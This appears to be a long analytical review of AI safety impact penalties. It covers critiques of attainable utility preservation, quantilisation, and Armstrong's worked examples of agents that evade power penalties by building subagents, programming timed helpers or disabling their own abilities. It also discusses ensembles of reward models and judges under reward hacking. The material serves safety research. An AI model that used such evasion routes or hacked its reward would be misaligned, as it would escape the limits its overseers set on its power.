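Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the proposal, thought the formula did not measure power at all. Turner had defined impact as a change in how much of its goal an agent can expect to achieve. But an optimal agent in a predictable world knows from the start everything it will do and how much reward it will collect, so its expectations never change, even when it seizes the control room. Turner agreed that chance makes no difference on average, because an optimal agent can't expect its own expectations to rise. The formula gives a penalty above zero only because it compares the agent's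 action with waiting for one step.

Shah then worked out what this comparison penalises. If the world is predictable, reward depends only on the current state, and waiting is never the best action, then all the benefit of an optimal action comes later. Its advantage over waiting is γ times the difference between V*(s′) and V*(s″). The formula divides by this advantage, so the penalty is λ/γ on every step of the optimal plan, whether the agent is taking over the world or crossing a room. Shah concluded that the total penalty was infinite, but that sum did not discount later penalties. With discounting, the total is finite, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, any λ above γ still makes the optimal plan worse than waiting forever.

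The same thing happens to the delivery robot with a vase on its shortest route. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.81 at the start and 0.9 after one step towards the far wall. The penalty for that step is therefore 0.09/0.081 = 1.11 times λ, the same as for seizing the control room. Going through the vase has a total value of 0.81 − 2.11λ. Turning aside first leaves the robot no better off than waiting, so that step is not penalised, and the detour has a total value of 0.729 − 1.9λ. This is exactly 0.9 times the value of the direct route, whatever λ is. The robot therefore goes through the vase if λ is below 0.384 and stays where it is if λ is higher, so it never prefers the detour.

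The threshold of 0.125 in the off-switch world may have a similar explanation. With Turner's usual discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for each optimal step is almost exactly λ, so eight such steps at λ = 0.125 would cancel a reward of 1. If so, the agent accepted shutdown because the total penalty for the route had become too large, and disabling the switch was penalised no more than any other step.

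Krakovna had predicted this kind of behaviour. She expected the agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise its reward, depending on λ. She also objected that the new formula can't prevent side effects even in principle, since breaking a vase doesn't make the robot better at delivering boxes. She proposed a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers would have to show that some value of λ leads the agent to choose the first option, rather than just switching it between the other two.

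Turner agreed that the formula was quite unsuitable for problems like those in SafeLife. He said it was meant for a superintelligent agent, which would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it and would object. This reply addresses the vase but not the prediction that the agent would either do nothing or maximise its reward.

Another of Shah's calculations suggests that the scale isn't the only cause. Shah replaced the division with a constant and assumed that waiting leaves the world exactly as it was. For an agent that never does worse than wait, the penalised reward is then equivalent to

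R(s) − k × V*(s)

where k = λ(1 − γ)/γ. This penalises the agent for being in a good position to achieve its goal, in direct proportion to how good the position is.

### Satisficing and quantilisation

Shah thought that removing the auxiliary goals removed most of what made AUP useful. An agent doesn't act optimally for goals it isn't pursuing, so its ability to achieve them changes as it acts. Those changes are a good proxy for power, except in strange cases or when the agent is trying to game them. Shah thought that without auxiliary goals the method was closer to satisficing or quantilisation, which were simpler and easier to understand.

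An agent *satisfices* if it looks for an option that meets a target rather than the best one. *Satisficing*, a survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, credits the idea to Herbert Simon in 1955. A robot with a target of 50 boxes a day would accept any plan that delivers 50, including one in which it seizes the control room. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable decision rules also covers agents that pick at random among the options that are good enough, so these agents tend to end up in whichever set contains most of the outcomes.

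*Quantilisation* is a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a distribution over actions that seems reasonably safe, such as what human workers would do. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If workers would seize the control room one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantiliser does so at most one time in 10,000. This guarantee depends on the starting distribution, which somebody has to learn or supply.

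Turner replied that Shah's criticism applied to the formula, not to the underlying concept of penalising gains in power as people ordinarily understand them. In the everyday sense, power depends on opportunities that somebody of roughly human intelligence could notice and use, so an agent that acquires a lot of money has gained power even if it always knew it would get the money. Shah answered that "be nice" and "follow norms" would also be solutions if designers could implement them, but accepted that there was more hope of defining power without reference to people.

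They also disagreed about whether the concept was clear. Turner imagined a factory owner who asks the manager, Shah, to make a lot of paperclips this month but threatens to fire Shah for upgrading the machines or adding capacity. Shah can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Shah asked whether this would allow the manager to repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or find better steel that reduces defects. Shah also couldn't see what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and put off answering them. Turner later told Krakovna that Shah and others had made good arguments against the equations, but remained slightly more optimistic about using the agent's own reward for superintelligent systems.

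### Turner's assessment

Even while working on the formula, Turner was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. A penalty lowers performance and makes training more expensive, particularly if designers start with a high λ and lower it slowly, so competition gives them a reason to weaken or drop it. The penalty would matter most if people could build powerful AI but didn't know how to align it. One developer who set λ too low or dropped the penalty could then cause a catastrophe, even if all the others were careful. Restraining each agent separately might not help if society lost control gradually through the actions of many systems. An agent that avoids gaining power also can't protect people from other AI systems that seek power.

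At the end of the 2020 series of posts, Turner gave an 85% chance that penalising power in the ordinary sense would prevent catastrophe, assuming the conjecture was true. Turner put the chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists at only 25%. A remaining problem was that an agent might keep its measured power low by limiting its own future actions, for example by building a subagent.

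Turner valued the work mainly for clearing up confusion. People had compared AI with chimpanzees, which aren't optimal agents, when arguing about whether it would seek power. After the theorems on instrumental convergence, they could instead discuss which reward functions were likely and what optimal policies would do under them. Turner also thought the research had clarified what people mean by impact. Repeated attempts to repair the formula had shown how an incentive to gain power can return after a designer tries to remove it.

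After finishing a doctorate in 2022, Turner judged AUP more harshly, calling it pointless for aligning advanced AI and regretting not having stopped work on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. Krakovna had also moved on from impact measures and agreed that they were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, but thought research on power-seeking was still useful. In October 2024, Turner wrote that AI had developed differently from how the early work assumed it would. A robot that runs on a language model would probably understand that people want a clean room with its vases intact, and would be more likely to break one by mistake than to save time. Turner still hoped AUP might one day help train such agents to ask people before taking drastic actions, but added that simply telling them to ask might be enough.

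## Subagents and self-imposed limits: when measured power misses real power

The machine that holds a robot's survival prospects constant is one case of a wider problem. Attainable utility measures what one agent could do. If that agent builds a second agent, called a subagent, and limits itself, its own attainable utilities can stay the same while the two together become far more powerful. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier designed impact penalties with Levinstein, analysed the problem in a series of posts and collected the results in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

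### A helper that can teleport

Armstrong's first example, in a post titled *Appendix*, is a grid world with a very long corridor. A robot earns its reward by standing on a blue button at the far end. Every three squares, an alcove contains a glowing square, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers don't want the robot to become that powerful, so they add an auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that the robot can't reach on foot. The robot's attainable utility for this goal depends on how close it is to a glowing square.

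Suppose the red button is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. A robot two moves from a glowing square could be on the red button in three steps, so its attainable utility is 0.9³ = 0.729. Waiting for a step has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.729, or about 0.656. A step towards the glowing square has a Q-value of 0.729, so the AUP penalty, before scaling, is 0.073. A step that keeps the robot two moves away has the same Q-value as waiting, so it incurs no penalty. So far the penalty works, because a high λ makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest glowing square, and reach the blue button without ever being able to teleport.

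Now suppose the parts for a second robot lie within reach. While the first robot assembles them, it stays two moves from a glowing square, and its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself, so each assembly step has a Q-value of 0.656 and no penalty. The finished helper goes straight to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. If the first robot has to be there too, the helper can carry it. Building the helper is worthwhile if walking to the blue button would take at least three steps longer.

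The robot has to assemble the helper in the right order. If the helper were nearly complete and still reprogrammable, the robot could order it to the red button, and having that option might raise the robot's attainable utility. The robot therefore fixes the program early and attaches the legs last. The program also keeps the helper still for its first two turns, so that it could neither help nor hinder the robot if the robot suddenly set off for the red button.

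### The term that stops moving

AUP penalises the difference between Q(s,a) and Q(s,∅). Once the helper is running, the first robot does nothing, so a is ∅ and the two terms are equal. The penalty is then zero on every step, whatever the helper does.

If the baseline is inaction from the start, the robot's attainable utility is compared with a fixed 0.729, and doing nothing no longer guarantees a penalty of zero. Let v(π₁, π₂) be the discounted reward for the auxiliary goal if the robot follows policy π₁ and the helper follows π₂. The helper's program, σ, determines how it responds to each policy the robot might follow. The robot's attainable utility is

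V(robot) = max over π₁ of v(π₁, σ(π₁))

while the most the two could attain if they both tried is

V(pair) = max over π₁ and π₂ of v(π₁, π₂)

The first maximum is taken over the robot's policies only, with the helper's program held fixed. Suppose either robot can earn the auxiliary reward, but the helper is programmed to ignore all orders and never go to the red button.

| Helper | V(robot) | V(pair) |
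|---|---|---|
| Not yet built | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| One move from a glowing square | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| On the glowing square | 0.729 | 0.9 |

The penalty depends on V(robot), which doesn't move. A penalty on V(pair) would have reached 0.171.

To escape the penalty, the robot has to give up some control over the helper it has built, which is why the helper must ignore orders. If the robot could send the helper to the red button by shouting, shouting would be one of the robot's policies, and V(robot) would rise too.

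The penalty still has some effect. V(robot) is a maximum, so the two robots can't collect more of the auxiliary reward than V(robot). If the helper's program sent it to the red button, the robot could collect that reward just by waiting, and V(robot) would rise. The penalty therefore prevents the helper from reaching the red button, though not from being able to reach it. But the designers cared about the red button only as a sign of teleportation, and the helper can still teleport anywhere else.

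Rollouts, which compare the two situations after several further steps, don't restore the original restriction. If the rollouts assume the robot does nothing, and the robot really does nothing, the helper can't tell the simulated case from the real one, so it has to obey the same weaker ban as under the baseline of inaction from the start. If the rollouts assume some other policy, the helper can behave well whenever it observes that policy and do as it likes otherwise.

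### Stronger but not weaker

A penalty on losses is harder to escape. V(pair) cannot be lower than V(robot), because the pair could always do what the robot and its helper would have done. So if the penalty keeps V(robot) from falling below the baseline, V(pair) can't fall below the baseline either.

Armstrong illustrates this with a helper that has no legs, so the robot has to give up its own. If the helper then acts independently, the robot can no longer get anyone to the red button, and it is penalised for the loss. The robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys it, but then the pair actually keeps the ability that the penalty was meant to preserve.

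Armstrong calls a penalty *indexical* if it refers to the agent itself. AUP is indexical, and so is relative reachability, which counts the states that this agent could reach. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of physical variables, which Armstrong nicknames "twenty billion questions", refers only to the world, so a change in the air pressure in Dhaka counts the same whichever agent caused it. The table shows whether, according to Armstrong, a subagent neutralises each kind of penalty.

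| Penalty | Stepwise inaction | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refers only to the world | yes | no |
| Refers to the agent, counts losses | yes | no |
| Refers to the agent, counts gains | yes | mostly |

The stepwise column is the same throughout because the agent's actual state and the baseline state are identical whenever the agent does nothing. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* explains that this holds even for the list of physical variables, at least in a deterministic world.

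Subagents therefore let an agent become stronger than an indexical penalty would allow, but they don't let it become weaker if the baseline is inaction from the start. AUP penalises changes in both directions, so a subagent has to keep the first agent's abilities from rising or falling. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to satisfy many such constraints at once, and Armstrong says only that an agent could "probably" build one. But the plan only needs a lower penalty than other useful plans, and an intelligent subagent can adjust the first agent's prospects more finely than almost any other action could.

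Armstrong thinks this result undermines the purpose of AUP much more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to limit power, while relative reachability was meant to preserve options. Naiff and Goel are more concerned than Armstrong about relative reachability, because a sufficiently powerful agent can do drastic things and still be able to reach most states afterwards. A subagent that gains power may therefore indirectly weaken the relative reachability penalty.

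### Turner's reply

Commenting on the teleporter example, Turner called the gap between measured and actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement. The revised formula, which penalises an agent for becoming better at its own goal, seemed to close the gap. A helper that kept the penalty at zero would have to stop the agent from getting better at that goal, so Turner asked why the agent would build one. The agent might want to smooth out small fluctuations in the measure, but there seemed to be easier ways to do that.

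One reader answered that the helper only has to make all the first agent's actions equivalent. If acting and waiting leave that agent with the same prospects, the penalty is zero, however well the helper pursues the goal.

The control room example, with γ = 0.9, shows how this could happen. Seizing the room incurred a penalty of 1.11λ because it raised the robot's prospects from 9 to 10. Suppose the robot can instead spend a step turning its own arms into a helper, which will seize the room on the following step. The robot can no longer carry boxes, so its prospects after building the helper are 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting would also have left them at 9, so there is no penalty. On the next step the robot waits while the helper seizes the room, and waiting is never penalised.

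This plan is worth 8.1, while delivering boxes is worth 1. No value of λ keeps the robot delivering boxes, because it seizes the control room itself if λ is below 0.81 and builds the helper if λ is higher.

If the helper takes longer to build, each step of construction would normally bring the takeover closer, and the formula would penalise that. In Armstrong's version, which develops a point first raised by a reader called Ofer, the robot cancels these gains by programming a delay into the helper. The helper keeps both of them idle for one turn if the robot finishes it on schedule, but starts work at once if the robot finishes it one turn late. At any turn, the expected reward is therefore the same whether the robot continues building or pauses for a turn.

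Turner listed this among the problems that remained after AUP's revisions. Turner wrote that its survival was some evidence that it was harder than the others, but not strong evidence, because people had often declared AUP doomed over a flaw that a better design choice then fixed. Armstrong replied that the history of impact measures supported the opposite forecast just as well, because people kept proposing measures and somebody always found a way to break them. But Armstrong had not expected the restriction on losing power to hold up, and conceded being surprised that this half of AUP had survived.

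### Limits without a second agent

Armstrong came to see subagents as just a clear example of a more general problem. A penalty that depends on what an agent could do in future gives the agent a reason to restrict its own future actions. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive.

In another of Armstrong's grid worlds, a robot's direct route to a blue button passes within three squares of a red one, and the red button again defines the auxiliary goal. If the red button is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the penalties for approaching it and moving away again add up to 0.50. But if the robot first makes itself unable to turn south, towards the red button, for more than thirty steps, it incurs a single penalty of at most 0.48 and can then walk past without further penalty.

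Armstrong compares such restrictions to Odysseus and the Sirens, but Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he would otherwise have steered towards the singing. The robot would not have turned south anyway. It gives up the ability to do so because merely having that ability incurred a penalty.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the incentive to the maximum over the agent's policies in the definition of attainable utility, not to the choice of baseline. If the penalty were a fixed function of states that didn't depend on the agent's available actions, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would gain nothing by shrinking its set of actions. Declaring the set of actions fixed isn't enough to get the same result, because the robot could jam its own steering so that "turn south" is still on the list but has the same effect as standing still.

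### Measuring the agent and its creations together

The obvious fix is to penalise changes in V(pair), but a designer would then have to specify which things in the world count as the agent's creations and what each of them could have done. Armstrong doubts that anyone can do this in general. The helper in these examples may need no intelligence, since it only rolls past the red button, which a boulder could also do. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to turn south. But a helper with a fixed program is no freer to turn than the boulder, so it is hard to say why its unused abilities should count when the boulder's don't.

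The boundary is even harder to draw when an agent can influence people. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building anything. If the factory robot talks the night shift into seizing the control room, a measure limited to machines it has assembled would not count the robot's gain in power. A measure that includes everyone it has influenced would give the robot a reason to keep the night shift weak. One of Armstrong's readers compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible for a vase that their son breaks, which depends on his age and many other factors. The reader concluded that a robust measure would have to include details of its particular environment. Turner thought responsibility was a distraction and still expected a simple solution.

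*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines the system to include its subagents. The agent has an explicit action for launching a subagent, and the environment's state lists every running subagent. Each subagent inherits the same five objectives in the same order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. Nayebi proves a bound on the chance that such a system acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, and the bound allows for errors in what the system has learned.

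Nayebi presents the low-impact objective as an extension of AUP, but its formula averages the expected changes in features of the state, such as whether the off-switch works, and contains no maximum over the agent's policies. An agent therefore can't lower this penalty simply by giving up actions it would never take. However, the formula doesn't measure what the agent has become able to do unless the designer includes features that track ability. The list of subagents also covers only what the agent launches through the official action, so it would omit a boulder, or night-shift workers the agent has persuaded to help.

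The scores that Overman and Bayati use in place of Q-values likewise need not depend on what the agent could do later. Whether these scores would stop an agent from building a harmful helper depends on how the scoring model rates building it.

### Other proposed repairs

Krakovna suggested a way to avoid identifying subagents. The designer could choose auxiliary goals so that any subagent would achieve at least one of them, for instance by rewarding every state except the one before the subagent existed. Rollouts would then show a difference between building the subagent and doing nothing. Armstrong answered that a penalty above zero isn't enough. Designers want the agent to do something useful, so they will lower λ until it does, and building a subagent may still be penalised less than any safe plan that completes the task. Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters.

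Another reader proposed replacing the no-op with a random action, so that an agent couldn't eliminate the penalty by always doing nothing. The reader then noticed that a helper could treat most of the first agent's possible actions as orders to pursue the main goal, which would make a random action about as good as any other.

A comment on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* suggests that an evaluator outside the agent could calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. The evaluator would then penalise a robot that had jammed its steering as though it could still turn. This would remove the benefit of a self-imposed limit, but the evaluator would need a reliable record of the robot's original abilities. If the evaluator accepted updates to this record, the robot could report that it will never take a high-penalty action, and the evaluator might then leave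 those actions out of the calculation.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a similar outside standard for agents that act on somebody's behalf. What the agent may do depends on its mandate and on a record of who has delegated what to whom, both of which are independent of its policy. If the agent interprets its permissions too narrowly, the resulting loss still counts against it. The standard defines permitted behaviour and doesn't measure power, but the agent can't change it by restricting itself, which is the property needed in Armstrong's examples.

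Delegation weakens human control even if no agent is trying to evade a penalty. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that when one agent sets a goal for another, the pair has more freedom over goals than either has alone, and the original human instruction constrains each further subgoal less. People can't check every subgoal at the speed these systems work, and giving that job to another agent raises the question of who monitors that agent. The law of agency partly addresses this problem for human agents, who may appoint subagents with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which explains this rule, suggests it could perhaps be adapted for AI and notes that stopping an agent may also mean stopping its subagents.

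A designer who inspects a finished helper, instead of controlling how the agent builds it, cannot always tell whether the helper is safe. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the safety conditions, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. The designer can check behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but a helper programmed to stay idle for longer than that would pass.

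## Whether several measures together are more robust than one

A robot can keep its attainable utility for one goal constant by building a suitable helper, but controlling several measures at once may be harder. Turner argued more broadly in 2020 that if power is useful for most goals, an agent that gains power becomes better at many different things, so there should be many ways to measure the gain. Turner thought this made it more likely that at least one would work.

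The argument could mean that designers should try many measures and keep the best. Suppose they have five candidates, each with a 10% chance of being sound. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But the designers also have to recognise which candidate is sound. Tests in small worlds can rule a measure out. The off-switch test, for example, counted against penalising only losses. A measure that passes every such test may still fail when a far more capable agent looks for a way round it. After comparing many versions of the penalty, Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

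The argument could also mean that designers should combine all the measures in one penalty. They then don't need to know in advance which measure will work on a particular plan, as long as at least one reacts to it. The combined penalty gives less protection if the measures tend to fail on the same plans.

### Independent and shared failures

A measure misses a harmful plan if its value hardly changes when the agent carries the plan out. If five measures each miss one harmful plan in ten, and the misses are independent, all five miss a given harmful plan with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the misses always have the same cause, that probability is 0.1, and the five measures together catch no more harmful plans than one would.

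Even a rare shared cause of failure can make a set of measures much less reliable. Suppose 2% of harmful plans escape every measure, perhaps because they involve a subagent, and the measures miss the remaining plans independently. If each of five measures misses 10% of harmful plans overall, all five miss the same plan about 2% of the time, which is 2,000 times as often as if all their failures were independent. Adding a hundred more measures of the same kind would barely change that rate.

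Engineers have made the same argument about software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and says its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. People have started experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply.

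*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference version. Six versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs.

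Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

Using separate versions still helped. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that the average program failed on about 700 inputs, while the average pair failed together on about 13. Joint failures were roughly 50 times rarer than single ones, but they would have been about 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently.

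About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these. The programmer with the most experience of similar systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

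Knight and Leveson suggested two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or compilers and tests may catch most of the individual mistakes and leave the shared ones behind. The second explanation is especially worrying for measures of power, because researchers have tested and repaired them using the same few cases, such as the crate, the vase and the off-switch. The remaining flaws may be the ones that none of these cases exposes.

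The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

Testing can rarely establish that failures are independent, though it can reveal that they are not. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. To be 95% confident that the five measures of power have a joint miss rate below 0.00001, a designer would have to try about 300,000 harmful plans without a single joint miss.

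Knight and Leveson's inputs were also random, whereas a planning agent searches for the plan that scores best after the penalty. Even if the measures were independent and jointly missed only one harmful plan in 100,000, an agent that considered a million harmful plans would find about ten that no measure detects, and it would choose one of them if it scored higher than the alternatives. Redundancy therefore protects better against accidental harm than against harm that an agent finds by searching.

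### Sum, mean and maximum

To build one penalty from several measures, the designer has to turn several changes into a single number. Overman and Bayati give a condition under which the penalty excludes every harmful action. They compare each action with a safe baseline action, such as waiting. Let B be the most that any available action gains over the baseline on the task, and let κ be the smallest combined penalty, before weighting by λ, for any harmful action. A harmful action can then beat the baseline by at most

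B − λκ

which is zero or less if

λ ≥ B/κ

With such a λ, the agent never chooses a harmful action if it breaks ties in favour of the baseline. Overman and Bayati add up the changes in all the measures, but the same reasoning works for any combination that gives the baseline a penalty of 0.

Suppose B is 10, and a harmful action changes one of five measures by 2 and the other four not at all. The sum of the changes is 2, so λ = 5 is enough. The mean is only 0.4, because four of the changes are zero, so the designer needs λ = 25. The maximum is 2, so λ = 5 is enough again. But if another harmful action changes all five measures by 0.4, the maximum is only 0.4, and the designer needs λ = 25.

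| Combination | One measure changes by 2 | All five change by 0.4 | λ that excludes both actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Maximum | 2 | 0.4 | 25 |

For a fixed set of measures, the sum and the mean give the same penalty once λ is rescaled. With five measures, for example, the mean with λ = 25 subtracts as much from every action as the sum with λ = 5. They differ if the designer adds measures and leaves λ alone. Under the mean, each new measure that misses a harmful action weakens the penalty for that action. Under the sum, such a measure leaves the penalty unchanged, but each new measure that reacts to ordinary behaviour raises the penalty for useful work.

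In the grid worlds, Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by what the agent could attain by waiting, which dilutes it much as taking a mean does. If an action destroys the agent's ability to pursue one of five equally attainable goals, the scaled penalty is 0.2. In SafeLife, they used the mean.

None of these combinations helps if no measure detects the action, because the combined penalty is then 0 whatever the value of λ. A very weak response is nearly as bad. If only one measure changes, and only by 0.01, λ must be 1,000 for the sum to deter the action, and at that value almost any detectable side effect stops the agent from doing useful work.

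Even moderate weights can block useful actions. Suppose a useful action is worth 4 more than waiting and changes each of the five measures by 0.2. The sum of the changes is 1, so with λ = 5 the penalty is 5 and the agent waits instead. If the designer penalises the maximum change, which is 0.2, the penalty is only 1 and the useful action is still worth 3 more than waiting. With the maximum, λ = 5 is enough if the designer has to exclude only the harmful action that changes one measure by 2. To also exclude the harmful action that changes every measure by 0.4, λ has to be 25, which raises the penalty on the useful action to 5 and blocks it.

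Those changes of 0.2 might be nothing but error. Because the penalty uses absolute values, errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Overman and Bayati show that if the errors of all the measures add up to at most σ, the summed penalty can be wrong by as much as 2σ, since the scores for the action and for the baseline can both be wrong. The designer then needs

λ ≥ B/(κ − 2σ)

where κ is the smallest penalty for a harmful action when there are no errors. With B = 10, κ = 2 and five measures that are each off by at most 0.1, λ has to be 10 instead of 5. If each can be off by 0.2, the errors could hide the harmful action completely and the guarantee disappears.

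Using more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of five independent measures flags a harmless action one time in ten, at least one of them flags it 41% of the time. Independence helps a set of measures detect harm, but it also makes the set more likely to obstruct harmless work. The designer also has to put the measures on a common scale, and there is no natural way to convert bits of empowerment into units of attainable utility.

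### Adjusting the weight to observed harm

Designers seldom know B or κ. Overman and Bayati avoid having to estimate them by changing λ after every action:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t, α is the average rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a harm of 1 raises the weight λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change when one step in ten causes a harm of 1.

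In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played two MACHIAVELLI text adventures, while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every available action five times, with separate instructions about harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In the game *Pendragon Rising*, the player without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 30%. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 8.2%, and the player kept 76% of the reward. Always taking the safest action would have kept 57% of the reward.

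Overman and Bayati did not repeat the games with a single evaluator, so the results don't show that five were better than one. In other tests, the rate of harm came close to its target with one to ten evaluators, and generally closer with more. The five evaluators in the games were the same model with five sets of instructions, which makes shared mistakes likely. Sonnet 4.5, which played the games, also supplied the violation counts that determined λ and the safest action. Any violation it failed to recognise would have left λ too low and been missing from the results.

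A smaller experiment compared the method with a fixed-weight version of AUP. The agent crossed a grid with eight species, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions used the same eight auxiliary goals, each of which was to avoid harming one species. The two agents did harm about equally often (on 22.5% of steps with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the adjusting one), but the adjusting agent earned more reward (70 against 62). In winter, the fixed-weight agent waited in one place for up to 33 steps, although there was little to harm. Even with a good set of measures, a weight that suits one set of conditions may be wrong for the next.

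Adjusting λ can't compensate for a harm that every measure misses. The guarantee assumes that every action except the baseline has a combined penalty above zero. If that assumption fails, raising λ can make the agent's behaviour worse. Suppose the factory robot can do a useful job worth 4 with a combined penalty of 1, or a harmful job worth 3 with a penalty of 0 because no measure detects the harm. While λ is below 1, the robot chooses the useful job. If λ rises above 1 because of other harms, the robot switches to the harmful job. Each time an inspector reports the new harm, λ rises further, but the robot doesn't switch back because the harmful job's penalty is still zero.

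### How many auxiliary goals are enough

AUP already combines several measures, because each auxiliary goal separately measures how the agent's abilities have changed. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals in the grid worlds, but found that five were enough. They took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals are correlated. If they were not correlated, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled the goal of avoiding the side effect.

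Turner and colleagues compared one, two, four and eight auxiliary goals in SafeLife and found that a single goal already worked well. The results for four and eight goals surprised them, because in the grid worlds extra goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. They couldn't explain the results, but hoped that a better understanding of the learned Q-values would.

The way they generated the goals may partly explain the result. When they varied the number of goals, they appear to have kept their default autoencoder, which reduced each view of the game to a single number. If so, the eight goals were versions of the same goal, and the seven extra ones added errors from their learned Q-functions but hardly any new information. The comparison would then be weak evidence about what eight really different goals would do.

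The correlation that makes an arbitrary goal informative also limits how much further goals can add. If attainable utility for every goal always rose and fell by the same proportion, a second goal would add nothing. If the goals were unrelated, we could learn nothing about the correct one by measuring the others. Real goals are partly correlated, and several can miss the same harm, as the factory's practical goals all miss damage to the night shift's hearing.

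Turner and colleagues suggested deliberately choosing more varied goals. A robot might first learn to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make goods with the factory's equipment. Its designers could use the Q-values from all three jobs as auxiliary measures when they give the robot a more ambitious task. The penalty would then cover broken vases, dirty floors and damaged equipment, without anyone having listed the ways to cause them. It would still miss any effect that doesn't matter to the earlier jobs.

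### Ensembles of learned judges

Researchers have also combined reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Training a language model to raise these scores can lead to *reward hacking*, where its answers score well without being good. An agent exploits an impact penalty in much the same way when it becomes more powerful without raising its measured power.

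In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues used artificially generated preferences to argue that an ensemble, or group, of reward models was an effective defence. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used preferences from people and reached a more mixed conclusion. They trained many reward models that differed only in their random starting points. Some differed from the start of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. Others differed only in the final stage of training on preferences.

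The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which answer was best. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of five led to better answers than single reward models did, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best.

Sometimes every reward model in an ensemble made the same mistake. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Summaries became too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality. In one case, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared several ways of combining the scores, and found that using the lowest score, the counterpart of using the largest of several penalties,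 generally did worse than using the mean or median.

Later studies found the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, training against the ensemble converges on the behaviour the bias favours. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on mathematics problems with several other models as judges. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the judges' scores kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

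Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on the effect of shared errors. If J judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.67 independent ones and thirty are worth about 1.94, and no number is worth more than 2. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5.

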